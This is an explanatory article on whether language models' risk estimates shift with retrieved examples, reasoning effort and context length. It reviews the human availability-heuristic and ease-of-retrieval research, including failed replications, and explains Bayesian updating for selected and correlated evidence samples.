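# How Retrieval Effort and Context Length Change AI Models' Risk Judgments

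## What is an availability effect, and how could a language model show one?

People often judge how common or dangerous something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. An availability effect occurs when examples that are easy to access shift an estimate of frequency or risk more than they justify as evidence about the true rate. People now ask for such estimates from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and researchers have started to look for the same effect in the models' answers.

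In a hypothetical example, an analyst asks a language model for the yearly chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant. With no documents attached, the model estimates 0.1%, or one year in a thousand. The analyst then pastes in ten reports of accidents at other plants and asks again, and the estimate rises to 1%, although nothing about the plant has changed. The higher figure could be right if the reports contain something useful, such as a faulty valve that this plant also has. But the reports were selected because they describe accidents, so they provide very little information about the base rate, which is how often accidents happen across all plants, including the many that ran all year without one.

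Something close to this arrangement already exists. *HARNESS* (Das, Wiggins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that draws on 65,107 safety documents from US Department of Energy sites, including incident reports and injury records. A planner submits a work plan, the system finds similar past events, and a language model writes a report on the hazards. This puts the model in the analyst's position, but the system does not test for an availability effect because the report lists what could go wrong without giving yearly probabilities.

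The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named the availability heuristic in *Availability*. By their definition, a person uses it when judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples or associations "could be brought to mind". The person doesn't have to recall the examples, because a quick sense of how easy it would be is enough, and people are good at estimating this. In one of the 1973 studies, 28 people had seven seconds to guess how many members of a category (Russian novelists, for example) they could list in two minutes. Across sixteen categories, the average guesses had a correlation of 0.93 with the numbers people actually listed.

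Judging frequency by ease of recall is a sensible rule of thumb, since common things are usually easier to recall than rare ones. It goes wrong when something other than frequency makes recall easy. For example, people recall words by their first letter much more readily than by their third. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, K, L, N, R and V, appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. Of the 152, 105 chose the first position for most of the letters. The median estimate for each letter was that it appears first twice as often as third. In fact, all five are more common in the third position, and a typical text has twice as many words with K third as first. Paying people for accuracy made no difference in a variant of the experiment.

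However, Tversky and Kahneman chose the five letters from the only eight consonants that appeared more often in third place than in first in the word count they used. Someone who had only noticed that consonants often begin words would also have misjudged all five, without recalling any words. The experiment recorded people's judgments but did not observe their recall.

Near the end of the same paper, Tversky and Kahneman give an example closer to the chemical plant. They suggest that many readers will have felt the chance of an accident go up for a while after passing an overturned car.

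### Where a model's examples come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, explains the process for users of Anthropic's models. Software cuts the text into tokens, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. One token is added to the end of the text and the computation runs again, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 passes. The model produces an answer such as "1%" in the same way as any other text. The choice among likely tokens usually involves some chance, so the same question can yield different figures on different runs, and the analyst's single pair of answers would prove nothing by itself.

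Those probabilities depend on the model's training and its context. During training, developers use an enormous body of text to adjust the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. The weights then stay fixed, and they hold whatever the model has absorbed about chemical accidents from news stories, official inquiries and thrillers. The context is all the text the model reads when it produces an answer: the question, any attached documents, the earlier conversation and the answer so far. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes it as a "working memory", distinct from the training text. According to Anthropic's *parametric memory and context*, current flagship Claude models can hold up to a million tokens in context, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Text in the context affects the request at hand but doesn't change the weights, so ten accident reports can change one answer without affecting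 later requests that don't include them.

Training text is an unrepresentative sample of the world. People seldom write that somebody breathed, because everyone knows that people breathe. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) uses this example to explain reporting bias, the gap between what is frequent in text and what is likely in the world. Similarly, a plant that runs all year without trouble makes no news. Coverage is uneven even among events that make the news. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, compared English-language articles with recorded conflict events in 22 countries and found 0.29 articles per event for Myanmar and 63.9 for Israel.

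Models' judgments of popularity follow such counts, at least roughly. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) studied OLMo, a family of models whose entire training text is public. They counted how often 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products occur in that text, and had the models judge which of two was more popular. For the larger model, the resulting ranking correlated with the counts at about 0.80, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Part of that correlation comes from using only the 200 most and 200 least mentioned items of each type in the sample. Among the most mentioned alone, it was 0.51. Popular things also get written about more, and Wikipedia page views correlated with the same counts at 0.76. The result is therefore about as consistent with a model that has learned what is popular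 as with one that judges popularity by mentions.

The evidence on risk is less clear. Nemkova gave two older models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, only a country and a period, and asked whether fighting there would escalate. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the least covered countries, and GPT-4o predicted it in none of the 120 cases from the most covered. A simple availability effect would produce the opposite pattern, with more predictions of escalation for the most covered countries. But escalation was in fact more frequent in the least covered countries (53 of 210 cases, against 5 of 120), so the models may have learned which places are violent, and the comparison cannot isolate the effect of coverage.

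Examples in the context are easier to study because someone, or often a program, has to put them there. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search tool finds documents and places them in the model's context before it answers. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which connected a trained model to a searchable external store so that its knowledge could be updated by replacing the store. The Oak Ridge system follows steps that are now common. It cuts documents into passages and turns each passage, and the query, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then discards the passages that are too different from the query, ranks the rest, and gives the model the top few. Because this procedure selects passages for their similarity to the query, a query about accidents retrieves passages about accidents, regardless of what share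 of plants had one.

Reasoning effort is how much intermediate text a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's guide for developers lists settings from "none" to "max" and gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens for this text. The text takes up room in the context and the model reads it like any other text, so a model that thinks longer about chemical accidents may write out examples that it then reads. The setting can also change how much the model looks up. Hallie points out that a higher effort level makes the model read more files in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so comparing "low" with "high" effort may also mean comparing different amounts of retrieval.

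### What an experimenter can vary

"More examples" can mean several things, and experiments that look alike may be changing different ones.

The analyst could ask the model to list ten accidents at chemical plants and then estimate the yearly chance of such an accident. The model would recall the examples from its training or make them up, so the analyst would control only how many it lists. Alternatively, the analyst could show the model ten cases chosen in advance, which controls the content and requires no recall. With a search tool, nobody chooses the cases in advance. Asking for ten documents instead of three also changes which kinds of documents the model sees, since lower-ranked matches resemble the query less.

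Tversky and Kahneman noticed a similar difficulty with human memory. A clinician who wonders whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide may think back to similar patients, to patients who attempted suicide, or to patients who fit both descriptions. The clinician can estimate how often such patients attempt suicide only by recalling similar patients whether or not they made an attempt.

All of these changes also make the text longer, and length might matter regardless of content. To test this, researchers pad the context with irrelevant material. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a four-digit code in texts of up to about 32,000 tokens and tested whether small models could retrieve it. One model with 1.5 billion weights retrieved the code at least 96% of the time when the padding was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. When the padding was instead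 statements in the same form as the correct one, some of which gave a different code for the same item, the model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and above.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) suggests the opposite. Performance on mathematics, question answering and programming fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even when the padding was blank space. Liu also found that blank space did harm on a multiple-choice knowledge test, so the disagreement may reflect the difference between looking up a fact and reasoning with it. These tests have right and wrong answers, and the analyst cannot tell from a loss of accuracy whether a longer prompt would raise or lower an estimate of 0.1%. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), however, placebo documents, which researchers add to measure the effect of adding any text at all, raised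 forecasts on their own.

### Number against ease

Psychologists have two accounts of how recalling examples affects people's risk judgments, and they predict opposite results. In the first, people judge by what they recall, so the more accidents they have called to mind, the more dangerous chemical plants seem. Asking for twelve examples should then lead to a higher estimate than asking for six (a number effect). In the second, people judge by how easy the recall felt. Six examples come easily, but by the tenth or so most people are struggling, and they may conclude that accidents can't be all that common if they are so hard to think of. Asking for twelve examples should then lead to a lower estimate than asking for six (an ease-of-retrieval effect).

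Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, tested these predictions against each other because the 1973 experiments could not tell them apart. In the letter study, people may have judged a letter more common at the start of words because such words came to mind easily, or because they thought of more of them. People usually recall more when recall is easier. Asking for many examples separates the two, because people recall more examples but find it harder to do so. Schwarz and colleagues asked for memories of assertive behavior and found that judgments followed ease of recall, though whether this result replicates reliably is a separate question. People can apparently also judge by the number of examples. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) describe a variant in which participants could blame their difficulty on distracting music. Those participants rated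 themselves more assertive after recalling twelve examples than after recalling six.

A model can show a number effect without anything like a feeling of ease. Ten accident reports in the context change the probabilities of the tokens that follow, and if they make a higher percentage more likely, the model's estimate goes up. When the analyst supplies the reports, the model doesn't have to recall any, so ease of retrieval doesn't affect the estimate.

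It is less clear what could produce the opposite effect in a model. Each token of a twelfth example takes one pass through the weights, just as each token of the first did, and nothing in that procedure obviously corresponds to strain. The estimate might still fall when the model has to give twelve examples. The later ones could be weak or repetitive, or the model could have learned from human writing that people who run out of examples tend to call a thing rare. A lower estimate would show that the model's answers resemble people's, but not how it arrived at them. Schwarz and colleagues checked for weak examples in their human experiments by having two judges rate the last two examples that some participants wrote, and those from the longer lists were no weaker. Experiments on models need the same check.

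### Scoring a probability

A shifted estimate may be better or worse than the original, and to find out which, researchers compare forecasts with what happened. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is a forecast probability, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a tenth of the events given a 10% chance will happen.

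Suppose ten plants run for a year and one of them has an accident. A model that gave every plant a 10% chance scores (0.9² + 9 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.09, and its calibration is perfect on these ten plants. If accident reports in the context raise the figure to 30% for every plant, the score worsens to (0.7² + 9 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.13, and the model's forecasts add up to three accidents when only one occurred. Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, because giving every plant 10% doesn't help an inspector decide where to go first. If the model had given 60% to the plant that had the accident and 10% to the others, the score would have been 0.025.

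The Brier score is poor at detecting exaggerated forecasts of rare events. With the analyst's figures, if 1,000 plants run for a year and one has an accident, forecasts of 0.1% for every plant score about 0.0010 and forecasts of 1% score about 0.0011, so exaggerating the risk tenfold barely changes the score. A calibration check clearly reveals the exaggeration, because the 1% forecasts imply ten accidents and only one occurred, but it requires records from a thousand plants, including those that had no accident.

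## How well established is the effect in people?

When people estimate how many deaths a risk causes, their answers tend to follow the cases they can remember. The evidence that they also rely on how hard remembering felt is much weaker, even though most published experiments on the question report that they do. We can't say whether a language model judges risks "like a person" without knowing whether people rely on the cases they recall or on how hard recall feels, because the two predict opposite effects of asking for more examples.

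### Six examples or twelve

Schwarz and colleagues ran three experiments in Germany with the same design. Each student described six or twelve examples of either their own assertive behavior or their own unassertive behavior, then rated how assertive they were. Pretests had shown that most people could easily come up with eight or nine examples but struggled to get past ten. To hide the purpose of the first experiment, the researchers told its 40 participants, all women, that they were helping to develop role-playing scenes for relaxation training.

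In the first two experiments, people rated themselves less assertive after recalling twelve occasions when they had been assertive than after recalling six. They rated themselves more assertive after recalling twelve occasions when they had been unassertive than after recalling six. The table gives the average self-ratings, with higher numbers meaning more assertive.

| Experiment | 6 assertive | 12 assertive | 6 unassertive | 12 unassertive |
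|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (40 people, scale 1–10) | 6.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Second (158 people, scale 1–9) | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Third (78 people, scale 1–9), music no excuse | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Third, music an excuse | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.0 |

The pattern fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in the first experiment but met it in the second. Participants in the second experiment also heard either that most people had found the task easy or that most had found it hard, and this made no significant difference. That counts against a rival explanation, in which people assumed from the request for twelve examples that twelve was normal and felt unassertive because they came up with fewer.

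The third experiment tested whether the feeling of difficulty was responsible for the effect by giving the women another explanation for that feeling. All 78 women listened to meditation music while they wrote. The researchers told some of them that the music brought back memories of assertive behavior, and told the others that it brought back memories of unassertive behavior. A woman who struggled to list twelve assertive occasions could then blame the music if she believed it favored unassertive memories. A woman who easily listed six could credit the music if she believed it favored assertive ones. Psychologists call this misattribution, since the music had no such known effect. When the women could not attribute the difficulty or ease to the music, the original pattern returned. When they could, the pattern reversed, and ratings were higher after twelve assertive memories than after six.

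This is the paper's best evidence that the feeling itself matters, but it is fragile. Each group had only nine or ten women. The overall pattern was significant, but none of the four differences between six and twelve examples would be significant on a conventional two-sided test. Participants in this experiment also did not rate recalling twelve examples as significantly harder than recalling six. The reversal is also hard to interpret. Women who thought the music had helped them find six assertive memories rated themselves as less assertive than women who thought it had helped them find six unassertive ones (3.9 against 5.1). As Schwarz and colleagues acknowledge, the women may have discounted memories that came too easily, which is different from counting up what they had recalled.

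Later researchers separated content from effort with a yoked control, in which one person writes a list of examples and another only reads it. Both see the same examples, but only the writer has to think of them. If long lists leave writers less convinced than short ones but leave readers more convinced, weak examples can't explain the writers' reaction, because the readers saw the same examples. However, the control doesn't rule out the influence of counterexamples that writers may think of while searching for more examples and leave off the list.

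A result from human writers is the wrong comparison for a language model that is given accident reports, because the model is in the reader's position. It is a better comparison for a model that has to list accidents before it gives an estimate.

### Does the result replicate?

The largest summary of this research is a meta-analysis by Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018), *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, which pooled 582 effect sizes from 263 studies in 142 papers, using a search that ended in April 2014. They left out yoked readers, who do not generate examples. In conditions meant to reproduce the original effect, where people judged the same thing they had recalled examples of, the average correlation between list length and judgment was 0.25 in the predicted direction, or a difference of about half a standard deviation between the short-list and long-list groups. In conditions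 where researchers expected the effect to weaken or reverse, as with the music, the average was −0.18.

Weingarten and Hutchinson also checked whether the feeling of ease explained the result. If ease were the full explanation, the link between list length and judgment should disappear once the analysis controls for how easy participants said the task was. About half of the link remained, so something else probably contributed, even if the effect is real.

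Journals tend to prefer positive results, so a meta-analysis can miss studies that found no effect. A small study needs a large effect to reach significance, so when null results go unpublished, the small studies that do get published tend to report large effects. Weingarten and Hutchinson found this pattern and corrected for it in three ways. Trim-and-fill, which adds hypothetical missing studies until the spread of results is symmetrical, added 88 studies and lowered the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.16. The other two methods, PET and PEESE, use the relationship between effect size and precision to estimate what a study with no sampling error would find. PET gave 0.10 and PEESE gave 0.19. Weingarten and Hutchinson preferred 0.19, following a common rule for choosing between the two. They concluded that publication bias had inflated the effect by perhaps a quarter to a third but had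 not created it.

Two large replications cast doubt on the effect. *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?*, a post by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack on the Replication Index blog, describes a project, published in 2019, in which Yeager and colleagues repeated twelve experiments in a nationally representative sample. Eleven replicated, but the assertiveness experiment showed no significant effect in about 1,325 people. In 2021, Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer reported a failed replication with 661 people, which Schimmack describes as the first to be preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their plan before collecting data.

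On the meta-analysis's scale, these two results are correlations with magnitudes of about 0.03 and 0.05. Samples this large would almost certainly have detected a correlation of 0.19, so even the corrected figure looks too high for judgments of assertiveness.

Long lists still seem to feel difficult, even in studies where they don't change people's judgments. Groncki and colleagues also ran three studies with eyewitnesses, who gave few or many reasons for an identification, or few or many instances of having a good or bad memory. The longer list felt harder in three of their four studies, but it didn't change the judgment that followed in any of them. Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm (2025), in *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, found the same pattern in two preregistered experiments with 392 people in total. They showed participants brand logos paired with pleasant or unpleasant words,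 asked them to recall one word per logo or several, and then asked how much they liked the brand. Recalling several words felt much harder but had no detectable effect on liking. People who said that recall was easy did give ratings that followed the words more closely, but this is a correlation, and they may have paid more attention. Ingendahl and colleagues suggest that difficulty may be uninformative when everyone knows that the list of words was short. If so, difficulty could still affect judgments when the number of possible examples is open-ended, as it is with accidents.

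Schimmack goes further and argues that publication bias could explain the whole literature. By his account, the regression that produced the 0.10 and 0.19 estimates gave tiny studies the same weight as huge ones. Seven of its data points had fewer than ten participants each, and six of those came from one unpublished dissertation on 198 children. Weingarten and Hutchinson had entered the dissertation's results separately by age and topic. These small null results made the effects in small studies look less inflated than they were. When Schimmack weighted the studies by size, the 0.10 estimate fell to 0.006. He then took one main test from each study in a new set of 128 published studies, some of them more recent, and got an estimate of 0.02.

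Of those 128 studies, 83% reported a significant result. But the results cluster just past the threshold for significance, and Schimmack estimates from the shape of that cluster that only about 8% of all the tests researchers ran would have been significant. On this view, the rest went unpublished or became significant through flexible analysis.

The effect may not be zero everywhere. Schimmack's weighted estimate depends heavily on a few large samples, and small studies can show large effects for reasons other than bias, such as researchers reasonably recruiting fewer people when they expect a strong effect. Schimmack also lists 36 studies with results strong enough that some may be real, although five of them come from a researcher who later retracted eight articles. In one set, people who recalled a few low-priced products rated a shop as cheaper than people who recalled many. Most people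 have a settled view of their own assertiveness but probably none of a particular shop's prices, or of the yearly chance of an accident at a chemical plant, so an ease-of-retrieval effect on unfamiliar risks remains possible. But the large replications, which need no correction for publication bias, found no effect in the assertiveness task that made it famous.

### Estimating causes of death

Research on risk itself began with a different question, namely how well people know what kills others. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) covered 41 causes of death with known yearly rates in the United States. In one experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, judged which cause in each of 106 pairs was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely. In another,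 74 students estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. Each student started from one true figure, either 50,000 deaths from motor vehicle accidents or 1,000 from electrocution.

People could generally tell which of two causes of death was more common when one was at least twice as common as the other. But their frequency estimates were far off, and Lichtenstein and colleagues separated the errors into a primary and a secondary bias.

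The primary bias is that people overestimate small frequencies and underestimate large ones. Botulism killed about 2 Americans a year, but the students who started from the motor vehicle figure estimated 379 deaths on average. Heart disease killed about 738,000, and they estimated 25,900.

The secondary bias is that people overestimate or underestimate particular causes of death relative to others of similar frequency. Tornadoes killed about 90 people a year and lightning about 107, but the same students estimated 688 and 128. Their estimates were also relatively high for floods, homicide and car accidents, and relatively low for diabetes, asthma and stroke.

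Students who had seen a starting figure of 50,000 gave higher estimates than the others for 34 of the 41 causes. Experiments on models need to account for this, since a large number in a document could raise an estimate even if the document contains no examples.

Lichtenstein and colleagues linked the secondary bias to availability. They found that over 184 days a local newspaper reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicide was the more common cause of death. Across 40 causes of death, the number of deaths the newspaper reported correlated at almost 0.6 with the secondary bias. They also told people that publicity and vivid memories can distort such judgments and asked them to resist, but this did not improve the answers.

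The newspaper result is the basis for the common claim that sensational news makes people exaggerate sensational dangers. But it is only a correlation, and the students may never have read the reports that the researchers counted. In 2024, Pachur's *The Perception of Dramatic Risks* again found that media coverage was biased toward dramatic causes of death, but did not find that people generally overestimate those causes. A model that exaggerates tornado deaths after training on news would therefore not necessarily be making the same mistake as people.

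The primary bias has a simpler explanation than availability. Someone who is unsure of a number is wise to move the guess toward the average for similar things, which raises low values and lowers high ones. An uncertain model could do the same, so estimates that are too high for botulism and too low for heart disease would not show that it relies on remembered examples.

### Memory, media and dread

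Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser objected in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (2005) that researchers had mostly used availability to explain results after the fact. To test it, they defined four procedures a person might use to decide which of two risks kills more people.

With availability by recall, a person counts the deaths from each risk among family, friends and acquaintances. Someone who remembers two deaths from heart attacks and none from breast cancer concludes that heart attacks kill more people. With fluency, the person judges by how easily cases would come to mind, without retrieving any. Hertwig and colleagues could not observe that ease directly, so they estimated it from how often the name of each risk appears in print.

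The other two procedures don't use availability. In the regressed-frequency account, people keep a roughly accurate tally of how often things happen, but their estimates shrink toward the average because memory is noisy. In the risk-category account, someone who knows little about ovarian cancer or lightning relies on the belief that diseases generally kill more people than natural hazards.

The researchers compared the predictions with people's judgments about three sets of risks: the causes of death from the 1978 study, types of cancer, and infectious diseases. Availability by recall and regressed frequency predicted the choices best, and almost equally well. The near tie makes it hard to prove that people use availability. Common causes of death tend to leave more cases in a person's circle, so counting remembered cases usually gives the same answer as keeping a noisy tally of all cases.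 Fluency predicted the choices less well, but it was measured by counts of printed words, which may be a poor measure of what people find easy to recall.

People may instead judge risks by how they feel about them, an account known as the affect heuristic. The risk that arouses more dread would then seem more common. Dread could produce much the same errors as availability, because the causes of death that people remember easily are often the ones they dread. In *How Do People Judge Risks* (2012), Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann tested the two accounts against each other with Swiss students, using 24 types of cancer in one study and a mixed set of causes of death in another. They asked the students which risks killed more people, how much public money should go toward saving one person from each and, in the second study, which cause carried the higher risk of death.

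Availability by recall matched the answers best overall. Dread mattered relatively more for the questions about money and perceived risk than for the question about frequency. This makes sense, since a person may reasonably want to spend more to prevent a death that seems especially terrible without thinking it more common. Some answers fitted a mixture of recall and dread. The students' media exposure played a negligible part. The wording of the question therefore matters when comparing people with models. People seem to weigh recall and dread differently when asked "How many people die of this each year?" and "How risky is this?", and a model's answer to the second question may reflect the emotional tone of its training text.

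The deaths in one's own circle are a fairly good guide to how common different causes of death are. Pachur and colleagues found that direct experience tracked the real frequencies well, and much better than dread did. This fits the 1978 data, in which ratings of how much people had personally encountered each cause of death correlated at 0.82 with the true frequencies, while newspaper counts correlated with them only weakly. Personal experience can still mislead. Lichtenstein and colleagues noted that students know few people who have died of stroke and other diseases of old age, and the students underestimated such causes. Most people can also recall no deaths from rare causes such as botulism, because their circles are small, so they cannot judge which of two rare causes is more common by counting cases.

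### Which effect to compare models with

The ease-of-retrieval effect is a poor standard for comparing models with people, because a famous set of experiments found it but larger ones have failed to reproduce it. A model that gives a lower estimate after listing twelve accidents than after listing six matches the famous results, but a higher estimate wouldn't show that the model differs from people.

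People judge things to be more frequent when more cases of them come to mind, and this finding is a firmer basis for comparison with models. A controlled experiment in Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 paper supports it. As Schwarz and colleagues recount, people heard a list of 19 famous men and 20 less famous women, or the reverse, and said that the sex with the famous names was more numerous. They could recall about 50% more of the famous names than of the others. Like the letter study, this experiment cannot separate the effect of how many names people recalled from the effect of how easily they recalled them. This ambiguity matters little for a comparison with models, because the more accessible names led to a higher estimate under either explanation, and the correct count was known.

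The names experiment did not involve risk. The studies of social circles did, but they could not control which deaths people remembered. Together they make it reasonable to expect that a person who can think of more cases will give a higher estimate of frequency. They do not show how much higher, so there is no human figure to compare with the size of a model's shift. The human cases are also a different kind of sample from the analyst's accident reports, because people's relatives are not selected by how they will die.

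## When should more examples change a risk estimate?

An estimate can rise after more examples without being biased. An inspector who expects one accident per hundred plants but finds three in a random sample of a hundred should raise the estimate. The analyst's ten accident reports are weak evidence of a higher rate, because a search for accidents would have returned ten at almost any accident rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the amount by which each sample should change an estimate.

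### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to follow when it compares two hypotheses:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

H₁ and H₂ are the hypotheses, for instance that 2% of plants have an accident each year and that 1% do, and E is the evidence. P(H₁) is the probability of H₁ before seeing the evidence, and P(H₁ | E) is its probability afterwards. P(E | H₁) is the probability of the evidence if H₁ is true. The terms with H₂ are defined the same way. From left to right, the three fractions are the posterior odds, the likelihood ratio and the prior odds.

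According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, likelihood ratios "carry the full import of the evidence". A gruesome accident report therefore deserves no more weight than a dull one unless it is more probable under one hypothesis than under the other.

Suppose someone draws one plant's record for one year at random, and it shows an accident. That is twice as probable at an annual accident rate of 2% as at 1%, so the likelihood ratio is 2. A record with no accident has a ratio of 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99, which very slightly favors the lower rate. The ratios of independent records multiply, so three accidents give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, 97 records without accidents give about 0.37, and all 100 records give about 3. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the 2% rate a probability of about 75%. A search for accident reports would leave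 out the 97 accident-free records, which hardly matter individually but together reduce the ratio from 8 to about 3.

### A random sample

The true rate could be any number, so statisticians often describe their uncertainty about it with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Roughly speaking, a and b say how many records with and without an accident a person's existing knowledge is worth. The mean estimate is a / (a + b). If k of n random records show an accident, the update is simple addition:

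Beta(a, b) → Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

This is the beta-binomial update. Its name comes partly from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of k accidents in n independent records.

A person whose prior is Beta(1, 99) has a mean estimate of 1%. After finding three accidents in 100 random records, that person should update to Beta(4, 196), which has a mean of 4/200, or 2%. The new estimate is halfway between the old 1% and the sample's 3% because the prior has the same weight as 100 records.

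Engineers use the same method with stronger and weaker priors. NASA's *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate* gives a formula based on Beta(0.5, 0.5), a prior with the weight of only one record. With that prior, three failures in 100 attempts would give an estimate of about 3.5%. Training slides from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, use Beta(0.957, 190), which has a mean of 0.5%, for the chance that a reactor component fails to start. The same three failures in 100 attempts would raise that estimate to only about 1.4%.

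How far the estimate should move depends on how firm it was at first, and a language model's answer of "1%" doesn't show that. An experimenter who shows the model a random sample may therefore know which way the estimate should move but not how far.

### A selected sample

Suppose the person with the 1% estimate asks a search tool for ten accident reports and gets ten. The archive covers 100,000 plant-years (a plant-year is one plant running for one year), so it holds about 1,000 accidents if the rate is 1% and about 2,000 if it is 2%. The search returns ten either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the number of reports is no reason to change the estimate. This holds however strong the prior is, which makes selected samples a cleaner test of a model than random ones.

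Someone who overlooked the selection might treat the reports as ten accidents in ten random records and update to Beta(11, 99), with a mean of 10%. If the search had returned fifty reports, the same mistake would give Beta(51, 99) and a mean of 34%, so the estimate would depend on how many reports the search tool was set to return.

In *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) added a term to Bayes' rule for whether a case could have entered the sample. In one experiment testing whether people take selection into account, 100 students played scientists on an unexplored island and saw 20 small birds, all with an invented property called plaxium blood. Half of the students learned that the expedition had sampled only small birds. The others learned that it had sampled only animals that had tested positive for plaxium blood. Students in the second group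 were less willing to conclude that other animals had it too. Their caution makes sense, because if owls or lizards had plaxium blood, the sample should have included some.

The screened birds are evidence about which animals have plaxium blood, though not about how common it is. Accident reports can be informative in the same way. If a search for accidents at any kind of chemical plant returns ten reports and all ten involve the same solvent, that may justify a higher risk estimate for a plant that uses it. Before raising the estimate, someone would need to check how many plants use the solvent and whether the search favored those reports because the query mentioned it.

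### When a search comes up short

The ten reports have a likelihood ratio of 1 only because the archive was practically certain to contain ten. A smaller archive with a complete record of 500 plant-years should hold about five accidents at a rate of 1% and about ten at 2%. If the analyst asks for ten and a search of every record finds only four, that result is good evidence for the lower rate, because it is about ten times as probable at 1% as at 2%. Finding ten would be evidence for the higher rate, because the chance that such an archive holds at least ten accidents is about 54% at 2% and only 3% at 1%.

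Difficulty in finding examples can be a valid sign that an event is rare, so a lower estimate after a hard search can be correct. The same is true of memory, since common things are usually easier to recall. Tversky and Kahneman cited research showing that people list members of a category quickly at first and then more and more slowly, so the number they list in the first few seconds can indicate how many they will list in all.

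*When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* uses Bayesian inference to show that the significance of a missing case depends on how much anyone should have expected to find it. If accidents happen at a rate of 1% per plant-year and an archive records all of them, it will hold about five reports per 500 plant-years. It will hold about the same number if the rate is 2% and it records only half, so finding four reports can't distinguish between the two. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects that scientists who study the distant past rely on missing evidence even when they had little reason to expect any. Brewer thinks they are justified because they can use the gap to investigate related assumptions. For the analyst, one such assumption would be that plants report their accidents.

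A search tool's settings can also shorten its list of results. Systems like the one at Oak Ridge discard passages that are too different from the query, so four results might mean that only four passages met the cut-off.

### Reports that repeat each other

Ten news stories about one explosion describe one accident, and anyone counting accidents should merge them. Partial overlap is harder to handle. Suppose ten consultants each estimate a plant's accident rate, and they all rely on some of the same records. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that such sources are together worth a smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, restate their formula, which amounts to:

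effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of reports and r is the correlation between their errors. The formula assumes that all reports are equally precise and every pair is equally correlated. Ten reports count as ten independent reports if r is 0, as one if r is 1 because they are then copies, and as about 1.8 (10/5.5) if r is 0.5. Adding more reports at r = 0.5 barely helps, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is two here.

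Correlations this high are realistic. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between the judgments of medical experts, who often have similar training and see the same data. (Experts also agree when they are right, so their errors may be less correlated.) *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on a system for labeling products in online shops, measured errors directly in a panel of 21 language-model judges. It found an average error correlation of 0.36 and calculated that the panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that AI agents searching the same collection of documents may likewise provide much less independent information than the number of agreeing agents suggests.

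Overlap can weaken a random sample as well. Suppose the 100 records came from ten plants over ten years, and all three accidents happened at one badly run plant. If the correlation between years at the same plant is 0.1, ten years of records from one plant carry about as much information as 5.3 independent records, and the whole sample carries about as much as 53. If we scale down the counts of records and accidents to match, the estimate should rise from 1% to roughly 1.7% instead of 2%.

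Discounting can also go too far. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave four language models puzzles with a computable right answer. In each puzzle, two sources each made three reports about a yes-or-no question. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt included the correlation between reports from the same source. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth 3 independent reports at a correlation of 0, 1.70 at 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and 1 when they were copies. The formula above, which is exact only for normally distributed errors, would give slightly higher values for the two middle cases (1.88 and 1.36).

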